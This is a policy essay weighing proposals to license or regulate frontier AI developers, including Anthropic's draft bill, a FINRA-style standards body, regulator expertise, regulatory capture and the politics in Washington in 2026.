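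Under his plan, outside experts would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasted the plan with President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which only encouraged companies to share their models with the government a month before release.

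Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill, which resembles aviation law much less than the essay does. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research is no longer a ground for blocking a release. Only the Department of Commerce could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

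Airbus had to show that people could get out of the A380 in time. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, using evidence largely from the developer and the evaluators who reviewed it. The draft is therefore closer to an emergency power than to a licence. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, as Amodei's essay had called for, but a licensing law could do the same by letting companies appeal against a refusal.

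Amodei's list of proposals contains no condition on who may run a developer or sit on its board. If Congress adopted every proposal, a regulator could block a dangerous model at a company whose directors had lost control of the chief executive, but it could do nothing about that loss of control.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and licenses them. FINRA's members fund it, and the SEC oversees it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis hoped the new body could be working before the end of the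 year.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how a body of this kind normally works. Every firm in the industry has to belong. The members help write the rules, which have the force of law. A government agency can direct the body or veto what it does. A firm that loses a case can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

This falls between self-regulation and licensing. The industry pays for the body and helps to write its rules, as in self-regulation. But a company can't leave when a rule becomes inconvenient, and the government can reject a rule that is too weak. Whether it amounts to licensing depends on whether the body can stop a release. In Thomas's version it could, because a model would have to pass safety tests before a company deployed it, even internally. In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer could presumably withhold a model from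 the testers or release one that had done badly on the tests.

Thomas pays more attention to governance than Amodei does. He suggests that each developer appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body before they could sign off tests. An officer who signed a false statement could lose the right to do the job at any developer, while an honest officer who resigned could take the licence to another company. This would give someone below the chief executive a strong reason to refuse an improper request. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, Murati could have asked a named officer whether the model could skip its review.

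The body's own board would also have to be independent. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar majority of independents. However, he would require new members to have majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. He thinks this would produce independents whom companies respect, but it would also let companies reject anyone they expected to be strict.

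The idea had support within the government. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy reported in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that in July the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reported that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. No such body appears to have opened by early December.

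### Would regulators know enough?

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Pay is part of the problem. Thomas puts the cost of a top AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Thomas sees this as a reason to use an industry-funded body, while Amodei suggests the government could authorise private organisations to do the tests.

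Both solutions bring the regulator closer to the industry. The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system involved in the crashes. A licensing regulator, like a board, can be misinformed because it hears mainly from the people it oversees, so it would still need auditors and whistleblowers.

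A regulator's lack of technical expertise matters most for license conditions on tests and safeguards. It doesn't need to understand machine learning to see that a director's company depends on the developer for business, or to investigate whether a chief executive lied to the board.

### Would the leading companies gain?

Some critics think the large developers want regulation because it would protect them from competition. White House adviser David Sacks calls this "regulatory capture". *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that a slowdown negotiated by the leading companies could preserve their lead. The cost of a licence could also protect that lead. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $40 billion would spend about 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half.

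A size threshold solves much of this. The framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover only developers whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Thomas would include start-ups that train frontier models so that they have a say in the rules, and argues that the cost would be tiny compared with their spending on computing power.

Thresholds don't stop large companies from influencing what the licence requires. These companies could help write tests that their models already pass, and the law would then make current practice compulsory without improving it. They may also favour a friendly regulator. OpenAI wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to take the main role, but the L.A. Times column questions the center's independence because nearly every AI company belongs to an AI standards consortium at its parent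 agency.

This objection therefore applies mainly to licences as a remedy for broken commitments. The leading companies have less to gain from conditions on governance, which could take considerable power away from a founder who controls a company.

### Would the rules keep up?

Regulation has usually come late. The L.A. Times column notes that doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-19th century, but federal regulation of its cause began only in 1969. Amodei worries that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may need to pass a law.

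A regulator can update a licence's conditions without waiting for a new statute, if the original statute allows it. The Risk Evaluation Act mostly doesn't allow this. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models the Act covers, but the change would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. Thomas would leave such updates to the supervising agency.

A licence can also apply too late in a model's development. The Risk Evaluation Act's ban covers only models that leave the developer's custody, so it would not have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

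Licensing conditions on governance should stay useful longer than tests of model capabilities. A test of hacking ability may be useless within a year, but a rule that the safety officer must report directly to the board will make sense whatever the models can do.

### Would Washington allow it?

The Trump administration has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the November midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported a licensing law, overriding a presidential veto would take up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, because an override needs two-thirds of each chamber (290 and 67 votes if everyone is present). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

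A compromise might give up some existing protections. A September 2026 Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the bill overrode California's SB 53, developers could lose their legal duty to follow their own safety frameworks.

This objection is more about whether licensing is likely to be adopted than whether it is good policy, and it applies to both failures. The administration has also intervened more than its position suggests. Thomas reports that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A licensing law would at least require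 the government to state its criteria and defend its decisions in court.

Fitness tests for executives raise a more serious political worry. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a president could press a regulator to reject a critic or approve a friend. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 as its board reportedly prepared to remove him, and that he returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. Trump had no legal power over the appointment. If an AI developer's board dismissed a chief executive the president liked, a regulator under the president's control could make it harder to install a successor. Thomas proposes giving the decisions to a private body whose governors the president cannot remove, although the companies would then have more influence over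 who judges their executives.
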